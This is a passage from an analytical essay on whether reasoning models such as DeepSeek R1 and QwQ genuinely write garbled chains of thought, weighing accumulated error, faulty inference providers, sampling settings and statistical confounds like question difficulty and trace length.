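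Jose rejected the idea that models simply lose coherence over long contexts, partly because the models with illegible traces were not consistently the smaller ones. But accumulated error does not depend much on size either. For prose, Cao and colleagues found that models with 70 billion parameters drifted almost as much as models with fewer than one billion. At the rate of improvement they consider typical, reducing the error tenfold would take about $10^{10}$ times as much training data. Jose's observation is therefore evidence against a general weakness with long texts, which larger models tend to overcome, but it does not rule out accumulated error.

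The main weakness of this evidence is that it doesn't come from reasoning traces. The generated samples stopped at 1,024 tokens, less than one of Jose's chunks, and most of the models had no training beyond predicting text. Instruction training and a lower temperature each reduced the entropy, and the largest instruction-trained models ended up with too little. *Through the Valley* (2025), a paper on teaching small models to reason at length, similarly points out that earlier studies of accumulated error in chains of reasoning mostly used short chains and very small models, so they leave open whether errors also accumulate in long traces.

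Sinha and colleagues come closer by changing the errors directly. They gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to whole numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, they rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen fraction of the model's answers were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

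Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on the first turn, which the team attributes to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers into the history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy as the context grew, but still made more mistakes when the history contained mistakes. This experiment is the best evidence that a model's own errors cause further errors, because it varied the errors while keeping the length the same.

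The result did not extend to reasoning models. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to prioritize correct answers over continuing the pattern, or the errors may have had no effect because each turn began with a fresh reasoning trace and the old traces had been removed. Only the first would protect a model from garbled words in the trace it is currently writing. The experiment placed errors in earlier answers, not in the current trace, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

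Jose's own suggestion is that the habit of writing legibly weakens as the text becomes less like the training data, which can happen without a first mistake. He compares it to refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests and often mainly affects the first few tokens of the reply. If he is right, the onset rate should rise along the trace, and the prose should become clipped or odd before the first meaningless word appears. If the cause is accumulated error, the change should be more sudden, with normal prose up to an unlucky token and rapid decay after it.

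Sinha and colleagues' method could distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher would take clear traces from an open model, insert a few random words after 1,000 tokens in some and after 8,000 in others, and let the model continue. As a control, the model would also continue the same traces without the insertions. If the random words cause garbling equally often at both points, accumulated error is the better explanation. If they cause it mainly at the later point, or if the unaltered traces also decay faster there, the results support Jose's suggestion.

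R1 has produced incoherent output in long contexts in at least one other study. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) hid a sentence in about 120,000 tokens of unrelated documents and asked R1 to retrieve it. R1 succeeded in 95 of 100 attempts, but it sometimes became "overwhelmed". In their example, they asked R1 about what affects a user's mood. Within twenty words, its trace turned into an explanation in Chinese of a design pattern used in Java, and it never reached an answer.

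That failure came at the very start of the trace, when R1 had written almost nothing that could have caused it. This suggests that the prompt's length was the cause, since the prompt was far longer than the questions in Jose's study. The Chinese was also coherent, though unrelated to the question. A second test is more relevant because the long context was R1's own writing. Marjanović and colleagues asked R1 to state a historical fact, solve ten competition mathematics problems, and then repeat the fact. R1 skipped the first step in 30% of the 50 attempts. In the rest, it recalled the fact nearly 85% of the time, and the failures included some gibberish. The team gives no count of the gibberish and calls the general tendency anecdotal.

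However, nostalgebraist reports in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* that R1's traces are normally readable to the end, even when the task is hard and the trace is long, and the rerun supports this for GPQA. Length alone therefore doesn't garble R1's text, at least at the lengths these questions require. The model may not be the cause of the late pattern in Jose's R1 data, since a faulty server that disrupted the text at random moments would also produce it.

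### Why the final answer is readable

Jose found that the models always returned to legible text, which rules out the simplest versions of both theories. The answer would be garbled if garbling never stopped once it started, and it would be less legible than the trace before it if the habit of writing clearly weakened with every token.

Spontaneous recovery also can't explain why nearly every garbled trace becomes clear just as the answer begins. At the recovery rate in the table, 0.2 per 1,000 tokens, a garbled trace has about a 1% chance of becoming clear within any particular stretch of 50 tokens. Something must therefore happen at the start of the answer that makes the text clear.

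The tag that closes the reasoning is the obvious candidate for what makes the text clear again. In the examples R1 learned from, which its developers filtered heavily for quality, a tidy answer follows that tag. The tag is therefore a strong cue for clear prose and may outweigh thousands of tokens of nonsense before it. The clean answer shows that the models could still write coherently, but it doesn't explain why they had stopped, because accumulated error and Jose's suggestion both fit the evidence if the tag can reset the text.

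The reset also helps to explain why the answers stay clear. They are short, and at a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, a 400-token answer that starts clean has only a 2% chance of becoming garbled. Clean answers are therefore only weak evidence against a faulty server. According to nostalgebraist, R1 on a badly configured server lapses into token soup intermittently, in answers as well as in traces, and an intermittent fault would seldom affect so short a text.

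"Always" also covers only the traces that end in an answer, because a model that never closes its reasoning gives no answer to grade. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist found empty answers in many responses from one provider, Microsoft's Azure, and occasionally in Jose's original R1 data, apparently because the model had run out of room while still reasoning. If the most garbled traces are the least likely to reach the closing tag, leaving them out will overstate how often models return to clear prose. A study should report how many traces had no answer and how garbled those traces were.

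An easy way to test the tag's role on an open model is to keep all of a garbled trace and insert the closing tag in the middle of the garbled part. If the next sentence is clear, the tag is enough to restore the prose. For comparison, the same test can be run with an ordinary phrase such as "So the final answer is" instead of the tag. The last chunk of the bromobenzene trace suggests that a phrase alone may have only a brief effect, since R1 wrote a dozen clear words about "the number of possible organic products" before the text became garbled again.

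A readable answer may still depend on damaged reasoning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models work through long series of trivial steps while keeping a written counter up to date, and inserted blocks of other text. The blocks harmed the counter far more than the work within each step. If garbled text has a similar effect, a model could lose an intermediate result in the middle of a trace and still write a fluent answer.

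## Checking the server and the sampling settings

The constant-rate calculation above implies that a faulty server or a slightly high temperature could produce the late garbling that Jose found, so a researcher has to rule out both before attributing it to the model. The 2026 reruns of Jose's experiment tested the server for R1 but did not vary the sampling settings. They settled neither question for QwQ.

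### R1 on another server

Jose had released his code and results, so nostalgebraist could check where the R1 traces came from. The run whose averages match the paper's used the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, with three samples per question. Its configuration allowed two providers, Targon and Nebius, but the log shows that OpenRouter sent every request to Targon.

By April 2026 neither company offered R1 on OpenRouter, and only Novita and Microsoft's Azure did. nostalgebraist first let OpenRouter divide the requests between those two, found the empty answers from Azure described earlier, and then ran everything again on Novita alone. The questions, the code and the judge stayed the same. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* gives these results:

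| | Targon (October 2025) | Novita (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Standard deviation | 2.14 | 0.76 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The three Novita traces that scored 5 would be 1% of 300 rather than 0.5%, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion. The share of traces scoring 3 or more also fell by more than half, so the difference was not limited to the worst traces.

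nostalgebraist repeated another of Jose's R1 runs too, one that covered all of GPQA Diamond with a single sample per question, and again got mostly legible text from Novita. Jose had not recorded the provider for that run, so it says nothing about Targon in particular.

These results show that the garbling depended on some difference between the two servers, but they don't identify the difference. Nobody has named a specific fault in Targon's setup, and nobody can look for one now because Targon's R1 is gone from OpenRouter. DeepSeek's own deployment would be the best reference, but DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its API either.

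### Which server was at fault

We can't tell from legibility alone which of the two servers was running R1 properly. The original result could still be correct if R1 really does write garbled traces and Novita had altered the model in a way that cleaned them up.

The accuracy figures make this unlikely. Training adjusted R1's weights to make correct answers more probable, so a mistake in running those weights is much more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it. The server with the more accurate answers is therefore probably closer to the model that DeepSeek released. The alternative, as nostalgebraist points out, is that Novita was secretly running a better model under R1's name.

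If all of the roughly 300 samples per server were independent, the 11.5-percentage-point gap in incorrect answers would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The gap in fully correct answers is only 3.9 points, or about one standard error. Most of the net improvement is in partially correct answers, so the evidence that Novita's R1 gives fewer incorrect answers is stronger than the evidence that it gives more fully correct ones.

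The difference is larger when the comparison covers only the questions on which Targon's three traces had an average score of 7 or more. On those questions, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the servers because Targon's scores determined which questions were included.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a faulty server randomly garbles half of all traces on hard questions, and that 80% of the garbled traces and 50% of the clean ones end in a wrong answer. A researcher picks the questions for which all three traces were garbled and finds that 80% of the answers are wrong. If the same faulty server answered those questions again, only half of the new traces would be garbled, and 65% of the answers would be wrong. With a sound server, 50% would be wrong. Half of the apparent 30-point improvement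 would come from the better server, and half from having picked questions whose traces happened to be garbled the first time.

Using Jose's published data, a researcher could make a fairer comparison by choosing the questions from the scores of two Targon traces and counting errors only in the third. Until someone does this, the comparison across all questions, 40.3% against 28.8%, is the most reliable because it involves no selection.

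Better accuracy also doesn't establish what kind of fault Targon had. If a request omits a sampling setting, the provider's default applies, and defaults may differ between providers. If Targon sampled from the whole vocabulary while Novita discarded the least likely tokens, both could have been running the correct weights, and R1 itself would write garbled text under loose sampling. This remains possible because neither rerun's write-up includes the temperature or specifies which settings the code left to the provider.

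### What the 8-bit label meant

Jose had answered an earlier version of this criticism before the rerun. In a comment quoted in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, he recalled that some providers had returned legible R1 traces, but that they were marked as serving a quantized model. When he filtered them out, he "pretty consistently" got illegible traces. If quantization fully explained the difference, the legible traces, rather than the illegible ones, might be an artefact of a degraded copy of the model.

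The configuration file does not fit this account. It specified Targon's R1 with the label "fp8", and Novita's version also uses eight bits. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the two servers ran R1 at the same precision but produced very different text.

DeepSeek distributes R1's weights in an 8-bit format, and its repository for the model is tagged "fp8". A provider that labels its R1 "fp8" may therefore be running exactly what DeepSeek released. For a model released at 16 bits, the same label would mean that the provider had rounded the weights. Filtering by this label was a poor way to find faithful copies of R1, and may have excluded some.

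Jose withdrew the defence after the rerun. He replied that he should have tested the model's capabilities on different providers "rather than just using the Openrouter labels" to see which of them was serving it properly. He said the mistake had remained in the paper because it was his first, and because his uncertainty about the providers had left room for claims he felt he could defend to reviewers. He now thinks that standard was too low. In his view, the work should have been "a mildly interesting blogpost about a subset of the results".

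### The second rerun and QwQ

lbernick's rerun, which found no garbled R1 traces either, also used Novita's eight-bit version. It therefore mainly confirms that Novita's R1 writes legibly, and adds little to the case against Targon. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* offers the change of provider as one possible explanation for the different results, and notes that some of Jose's original files do not record which provider he used.

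When lbernick reran Jose's code on QwQ, GPT-4o scored the traces as about as illegible as Jose's, and possibly more so. This is the strongest result from the original study to hold up. But rerunning the code also repeats its settings. If Jose's requests set the temperature too high for QwQ, lbernick's did too, and both runs would be garbled for the same avoidable reason. lbernick's post does not name the provider for QwQ or give its sampling settings. The result has been repeated, but nobody has yet reported testing QwQ on a second known server or with different settings.

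Such a test would be much easier with QwQ than with R1, because a researcher can run QwQ on one suitable rented machine without any provider's software. Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, the model card (a page of facts and instructions that accompanies the weights), lists 32.5 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 65 gigabytes and fit on a single 80-gigabyte processor. R1 has 671 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1*, so even at eight bits each it needs more memory than eight such processors have.

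### How temperature lets in stray tokens

Most tokens in a model's vocabulary make no sense at a given point in the text. Each of these is extremely unlikely, but there are so many of them that their combined probability can matter. Temperature has a large effect on this total. The earlier formula for temperature can be rewritten to give a token's probability $q_i$ at temperature $T$ from its probability $p_i$ at a temperature of 1:

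$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

In a hypothetical case, the right token has a probability of 0.999 and 100,000 wrong tokens split the remaining 0.001 equally, so each has a probability of one in a hundred million. At a temperature of 1, the software draws a wrong token 0.1% of the time. At 0.6, the exponent $1/T$ is about 1.67, which shrinks small probabilities far more than large ones, so the wrong tokens' combined share falls to about 5 in a billion. At 1.3, the exponent is about 0.77, and their share rises to 6.6%.

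If every position in a 10,000-token trace were like this one, the trace would contain about ten stray tokens at a temperature of 1 and about 660 at 1.3. At 0.6, only about one trace in 20,000 would contain any. These numbers are only an illustration, because real models are less certain at many positions and their unlikely tokens vary in probability. But they show why a modest change in temperature can turn readable text into nonsense.

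Truncation is the usual protection. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, and discards the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. The table gives the combined share of the wrong tokens in the same invented case, assuming the software applies the temperature before it truncates.

| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p of 0.95 | Top-k of 40 |
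|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 in a billion | none | 2 in a trillion |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | none | 4 in 10 million |
| 1.3 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 3 in 100,000 |

Top-p admits no wrong tokens at the two lower temperatures because the right token's probability exceeds the 0.95 threshold by itself. At 1.3 that probability drops to 0.934, so top-p also admits about 24,000 wrong tokens to reach the threshold. Top-k is much safer here because it never admits more than 39 wrong tokens. A report that gives the temperature but not the truncation settings omits something that can change the number of stray tokens by a factor of thousands.

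Setting the temperature to zero isn't a solution either, because it encourages the loops described earlier. The software then always takes the most likely token, so if the most likely continuation is a repeat of the last sentence, the model will write that sentence again, with no random sampling to break the cycle.

### What the developers recommend

DeepSeek and Qwen both recommend settings between these extremes. In the model card for *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7, preferably 0.6, to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". The default settings in DeepSeek's repository are a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. In the card, DeepSeek also advises against using a system prompt, a block of instructions before the user's message.

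For QwQ, Qwen recommends the same temperature and top-p, and a top-k between 20 and 40 "to filter out rare token occurrences". R1's default settings include no top-k value, so a researcher who used them for both models would leave out this filter for QwQ.

The presence penalty, another setting on the QwQ card, may be relevant to the Chinese in the model's traces. It lowers the score of any token that has already appeared, which makes loops less likely. Qwen warns that a high value may cause occasional language mixing and slightly worse performance. The reason may be that the penalty makes an English word less likely after its first use, so a Chinese word with the same meaning could become more likely than the English one. QwQ was trained by a Chinese company and may well mix languages without any penalty, but a study of its language switching should report the value used.

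The settings also have to match the model. Together AI's *Prompting DeepSeek R1* repeats DeepSeek's advice to use a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 1.0 for the newer V4 Pro, and says that lower temperatures can "collapse the reasoning trace". Using R1's recommended temperature for every model in a comparison would therefore disadvantage some of them.

For QwQ, Qwen tells users to turn on YaRN, a technique that stretches the model's system for tracking the position of each token, when an input exceeds 8,192 tokens. An earlier version of the card, Qwen's *QwQ-32B / README.md*, put the threshold at 32,768. GPQA questions are far shorter than either, so Jose's study did not need YaRN, but a provider might have turned it on for customers with long documents. According to the card, vLLM, the serving software that Qwen recommends, applies the same stretching to inputs of every length, which may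 make the model worse on short ones.

Both thresholds refer to the input, and it is unclear from the card whether a long trace counts towards them. A server that handled positions far into a text badly would produce traces that start clearly and end garbled, much like those in Jose's study. If QwQ's garbling tends to begin near the same token count whatever the question, the handling of long texts would be a good place to look for the cause.

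### Faults inside the server

Correct sampling settings cannot help if the server calculates the wrong probabilities. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an error of this kind, which the company introduced on 25 August 2025 on some of the servers that run its Claude models. A change intended to make the software faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Truncation would not have removed these tokens, because the server ranked them among the most likely.

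A second fault, introduced the same day, affected top-k sampling. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and a bug in that method sometimes dropped the most likely one. The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the server processed together). The same prompt could succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

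The third fault made some replies worse by sending short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for contexts of a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too, so one person could see bad output repeatedly while others saw none.

None of the examples in the postmortem is as bad as the token soup in Jose's R1 traces, and Targon used different software from Anthropic's. But the postmortem shows that a server fault can put unrelated tokens into otherwise sensible text, even when the company that trained the model runs the server. Buying access directly from the developer therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault could similarly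 damage the wording of a reasoning trace while barely changing the benchmark score.

A researcher with a trusted copy of the model can test whether a stray word came from the model or the server. They give the copy the original prompt and the trace up to the first stray word, then check the probability it assigns to that word. At a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, a properly configured server draws only from the most likely words that together hold 95% of the probability. If the stray word falls far outside that set, the server was faulty or was using other settings. If the copy gives the word a substantial probability, the word came from the model. The test is useful only for the first stray word, because once the text contains nonsense, even a sound copy may predict more of it.

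### How much providers differ

Larger comparisons show that differences between providers are common. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent the same tests to competing providers of six open models. Accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B on multi-step mathematics ranged from 40% to 75% across 11 providers. On a simple classification task, all nine providers tested with the same model scored 100%. These first tests were small, so chance accounts for some of the spread in the mathematics scores.

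On larger benchmarks, He and colleagues found one provider whose Llama 3.3 70B scored close to the others on knowledge questions but much worse on multi-step reasoning. A quick factual quiz would not have revealed the problem. The faults that are easiest to miss in short answers may therefore be the ones that affect long reasoning traces.

Neither price nor quantization labels would have identified the bad servers. The typical correlation between price and accuracy was 0.05, and servers with the same label could differ sharply. The results also went out of date. When He and colleagues repeated their measurements after 13 days, the cheapest provider that met their standards had changed in 4 of 17 cases, mostly because availability had changed but occasionally because quality had dropped.

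In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) checked whether providers on OpenRouter were running the models they advertised. He asked each server 96 questions such as "Name a color", four times each, and compared its one-word answers with those of 94 known models. Of 96 servers that claimed to run one of 13 open models, 92 gave answers closest to those of the advertised model. One that claimed to run Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. Nostalgebraist's sceptic would have to suppose that Novita, too, served a different model without saying so. This can happen, but it appears to be rare.

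A server could run the right model and still run it differently from other providers. Parikh found that 22 of the 96 servers gave answers that differed measurably from those of other providers of the same model, and 18 of these were still recognisably running the model they claimed to run. One cause was that servers differed in whether they let the model reason. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a reasoning trace almost every time at 11 of its 15 providers, never at three, and in 38% of calls at one.

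Some providers also add text before the user's message. Parikh detected this by comparing how many input tokens each provider billed for the same question, and found 19 servers that billed more tokens than their competitors. DeepSeek advises running R1 without a system prompt, and hidden text would go against this advice even if the researcher had followed it. The extra tokens can also come from a non-standard template that the server wraps around the message. This could matter for QwQ, because Qwen says the output must start with the tag that opens the reasoning, or the model may skip its reasoning and give worse answers.

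*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that providers of the same model also differ in context length, the maximum number of tokens a server will handle at once. A low limit can end a trace before the model reaches its answer, which may explain Azure's empty responses.

A benchmark score can also miss problems with a server. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that scores alone cannot reveal a provider that sends only some requests to a different model. Occasional faults are just as hard to detect. If one request in ten goes to a damaged machine where accuracy is 40% instead of 70%, the overall score drops only to 67%. With 198 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so the drop would look like chance. About 20 of the traces would still come from the damaged machine, and a person reading them might notice the problem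 at once. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers the possibility that a provider deliberately gives benchmark questions special treatment when it recognises them.

### Checks to make before blaming the model

These checks cost little compared with a full study. Parikh's whole audit made nearly 37,000 calls and cost $7.20, although long reasoning traces cost more than one-word answers.

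1. **Use two providers, or host the model.** Tell OpenRouter to use one named provider and turn off its automatic fallbacks, then repeat the run with a different provider within a few days. Choose companies that run their own servers, since two that share a supplier could share a fault. If garbling appears on only one of them, compare their accuracy before deciding which to trust. For a model as small as QwQ, hosting a copy is better still.

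2. **Reproduce a known score.** Run a benchmark for which the developer has published a result, with the same prompt and settings. For GPQA Diamond, this means keeping the answer choices that Jose removed. The benchmark should require long reasoning, because He and colleagues' example shows that a server can do well on factual questions and still fail at multi-step ones. A score well below the published one is a reason to stop, but a matching score does not rule out an occasional fault.

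3. **Set and record everything.** Specify the temperature, top-p, top-k, presence penalty and maximum output length in each request instead of relying on defaults. Save them with the provider's name, the precision label, the date and the number of input tokens billed. nostalgebraist was able to trace the R1 results to Targon only because Jose's code had logged the provider. Fixing the random seed is not a substitute for repeated samples, because servers process requests in varying batches. In one test that Parikh cites, Qwen3 235B gave 80 different outputs to 1,000 identical requests at a temperature of zero.

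4. **Vary the temperature.** Run the same questions at, for example, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, with truncation on and then off, and count loops separately from garbled text. If the garbling disappears at the developer's recommended settings, the finding is about unusual sampling. If it persists there on a trusted server, sampling is a poor explanation. For QwQ, this is the most important missing experiment.

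5. **Look for garbling outside the trace.** Ordinary answers are too short to reveal a rare fault, so ask the same server for long ones, such as a 5,000-word explanation of a familiar topic. A server that corrupts tokens at random should garble these about as often, per thousand tokens, as it garbles reasoning traces. If long answers stay clean while traces of the same length decay, the cause is more likely to be something about how the model writes its reasoning.

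## Comparing accuracy and length across traces

If a model still writes some garbled traces on a sound server with sensible settings, the next step is to find out whether those traces end in wrong answers more often than clear ones do. Comparing the share of right answers in the two groups gives a misleading result if hard questions produce both more garbled text and more errors.

### How difficulty distorts the comparison

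In an invented example, a model answers an easy question and a hard question 100 times each. On the easy question, 90% of the answers are right and 10% of the traces are illegible. On the hard one, 30% of the answers are right and 60% of the traces are illegible. Within each question, legibility makes no difference to accuracy.

| | Illegible traces | Of these, right | Legible traces | Of these, right |
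|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 10 | 9 | 90 | 81 |
| Hard question | 60 | 18 | 40 | 12 |
| Both together | 70 | 27 (39%) | 130 | 93 (72%) |

The combined figures show a gap of 33 percentage points, although legibility has no effect in this example. The illegible traces do worse only because most of them come from the hard question.

Question difficulty probably explains some of the accuracy gap in Jose's R1 data. The most garbled traces from the Targon server ended in wrong answers about twice as often as the others, but they came mostly from questions that were also harder than average for Novita's R1, which wrote clearly.

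Averages for whole models are no better for this purpose. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports training runs that combined high accuracy in mathematics with some nonsensical tokens, but the averages don't show whether the traces containing nonsense ended in right answers.

### A hundred answers to the same question

Jose's best analysis controls for question difficulty by comparing traces only with other traces on the same question. He sampled QwQ 100 times on each question, then calculated the correlation between a trace's legibility and whether its answer was right, separately for each question. A correlation, written $r$, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. According to *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, the correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, with an average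 of 0.061. The post says he did this for every question in the dataset, but in a later comment on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* he says there were 100 questions.

A positive $r$ seems to mean that the clearer traces were more often right, since the post describes a correlation with legibility and Jose says in the comment that he was looking for correctness "going up for more legible CoTs". However, GPT-4o's score goes up as text gets harder to read, so a positive correlation with the raw score would mean the opposite. Neither passage mentions reversing the score, so anyone who wants to rely on the sign should check it in Jose's code.

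The relationship is weak in either direction. If half the answers to a question were right and half its traces were legible, an $r$ of 0.061 would mean that 53% of the legible traces and 47% of the illegible ones ended in a right answer.

The differences between questions may be mostly chance. When there is no real relationship, the standard error of a correlation from $n$ samples is roughly

$$\text{SE}(r) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

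which is 0.1 for 100 samples. If legibility made no difference on any question, about half of the correlations would still be negative, about a third would be further from zero than 0.1, and one in twenty would be further than 0.2. A mixture of positive and negative questions is therefore no evidence that garbled text helps on some questions and harms on others.

A researcher could test whether the correlations really differ by comparing their spread with the spread expected from chance. If chance alone would give a standard deviation of 0.1 and the observed one is also 0.1, chance is enough to explain it. If the observed standard deviation is 0.2, the variance is 0.04, of which chance accounts for 0.01. The remaining 0.03 corresponds to real differences with a standard deviation of about 0.17. For a more exact test, the researcher could shuffle the right and wrong labels within each question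 and recalculate the correlations and their spread a few thousand times.

The average is much more precise than the individual correlations. With 100 questions, its standard error is 0.01 if the spread is 0.1, and 0.02 if the spread is 0.2. An average of 0.061 is at least three standard errors from zero in both cases. So Jose is right that the relationship is close to zero, but it may not be exactly zero.

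Two features of the data could have made the average too small. First, a question's correlation is undefined if all 100 answers are right or all 100 are wrong, and some GPQA questions are probably like this. If a third of the questions were, and the calculation counted them as zeros, the average over the rest would be about 0.09. Second, the legibility scores are noisy. In *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, lbernick found that GPT-4o gave higher (worse) scores to coherent Chinese and to ordinary confusion. If coherent Chinese doesn't affect accuracy, traces that score badly because of it dilute any effect the garbled text has.

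Confusion could also create a correlation by itself. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) divides 500 traces from five open reasoning models into kinds of activity, such as exploring, carrying out a step and verifying. It then uses these to predict whether the answer is right. A large share of exploring strongly predicted a wrong answer, although hard questions could cause both.

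*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) addresses that objection by adjusting for the problem, the model and trace length. On H-ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, traces with wrong answers still contained more hedging words for their length. On a second set of tasks, the estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to count as a finding. If QwQ's hedging follows the same pattern as on H-ARC, confusion could explain all of the slight advantage of its legible traces, and garbled text might have no effect on accuracy.

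nostalgebraist concluded that the garbling on Targon did not help R1 reach the right answer. In the comments on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose objected that garbled reasoning might help the model and still be worse than clearer reasoning it could have used. nostalgebraist agreed, and explained that the intended comparison was with what the model could achieve if someone kept only its legible traces.

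Within-question correlations are a direct way to answer this version of the question. Jose estimates that about half of QwQ's traces are pretty legible. A developer who discarded the rest and resampled would need about two attempts per answer on average, and more on hard questions, but by Jose's figures would lose almost no accuracy. Rejecting illegible traces would therefore have less of a downside than it first appears. These figures don't show whether removing the garbled part of a trace would make its answer less accurate. Testing that requires cutting or editing the trace.

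### Long traces are more often wrong

Asking the same question 100 times fixes the difficulty but not the length of the traces, and length can distort the comparison in the same way. In another invented example, a model answers one question 100 times, and 80% of the 50 short traces are right, compared with 40% of the 50 long ones. Ten of the short traces and 30 of the long ones are garbled, and garbling has no effect on accuracy. The garbled traces are still right only 50% of the time, compared with 67% for the clear ones, and the correlation between legibility and correctness is 0.17. This is well above Jose's average, and the post mentions no adjustment for length in this analysis.

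In several studies, wrong answers tended to follow longer traces. Marjanović and colleagues found this for R1 on three sets of mathematics problems, and later for Qwen3 235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on two of them. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), a paper on training models to write shorter traces, reports the same pattern on three mathematics datasets. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), incorrect traces averaged 12.6 steps and correct ones 10.0.

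Difficulty can explain part of this pattern too, because these averages compare traces on different problems. *Correct, Concise and Complete* also finds that traces get longer as problems get harder. Scoring also produces some of the pattern, because a trace that hits the context limit before the model answers normally counts as wrong, however good its reasoning. In *When2Think* (2026), a study of when models should reason at length, the lengths of traces behind incorrect answers have a long tail that reaches this limit.

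Comparisons within a single problem are more informative. Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 traces from R1 for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, reached a peak and then fell. To see whether this was true in general, they rescaled the lengths for each problem so that the shortest trace was 0 and the longest was 1:

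$$\ell' = \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

They then averaged the accuracy across problems at each rescaled length. The curve had the same shape for R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Each problem's curve is rough because it comes from 50 traces in five groups, so the combined curve is better evidence.

The same team asked R1 to multiply pairs of whole numbers. It was always right for numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong for numbers of more than 12, however long the trace was. Accuracy rose and then fell with trace length only for the sizes in between. A test of garbling will have the same limitation, because accuracy can hardly differ between garbled and clear traces on questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

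Marjanović and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall. R1 may take a wrong approach and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the right answer and then wrongly reject it while checking. Garbling could be a third reason in their data. They ran the length experiment at a temperature of 1.0, well above the 0.6 that DeepSeek recommends, so some of the longest traces may have been incoherent.

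*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) uses a simpler method that would suit legibility scores. It sorts the samples for each question from shortest to longest, and then calculates the accuracy of all the shortest samples, all the second shortest, and so on. If $D$ is the set of questions and $c_r^{(q)}$ is 1 when the sample at rank $r$ for question $q$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, the accuracy at that rank is

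$$\text{Acc}_r = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D} c_r^{(q)}$$

Every question contributes one sample to every rank, so hard questions cannot be concentrated at one end of the ranking. A researcher could rank Jose's QwQ traces by illegibility instead of length, and compare the clearest 20 for each question with the least clear 20. GPT-4o gives whole-number scores, so many traces would tie, and the ties would have to be broken at random.

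In all of these studies, the model determined the length of its traces, and a model may write more because it is already struggling. Deliberately changing the length avoids this problem. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) gave models a series of instructions that made them write more, from checking each step to checking every step twice. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, made the fewest errors on two mathematics datasets at an intermediate length, and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on AIME problems. The difficulty of the problems cannot explain this result, because the same problems appeared at every length. But the instructions changed more than the length, and a model told to check every step twice may make errors because of the checking rather than the length.

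Some evidence also favours very long traces. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) sampled 128 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. It compared ordinary reasoning with Delethink, a method in which the model works in chunks and carries only a little text from one to the next. With Delethink, the model could use up to 128,000 tokens, and it reliably solved several problems that it had rarely solved in shorter traces. The gain did not appear on every problem, and the two methods differ in more than length.

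The best length therefore depends on the problem, which makes length harder to adjust for. If most traces on a hard question are shorter than the best length, the longer ones will be right more often, and so will the garbled ones if they tend to be longer. On an easier question, where most traces may exceed the best length, the same garbling would appear to do harm. An adjustment that assumes a linear relationship between length and accuracy would be wrong for both questions.

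### Dividing the score by the length

Jose did account for length when he tested whether harder questions drew more illegible text. He divided each trace's illegibility score by its length, and harder questions still had higher values. But dividing by length removes its effect only if the score is proportional to length. That is unlikely here, because a perfectly clear trace scores 1 however long it is.

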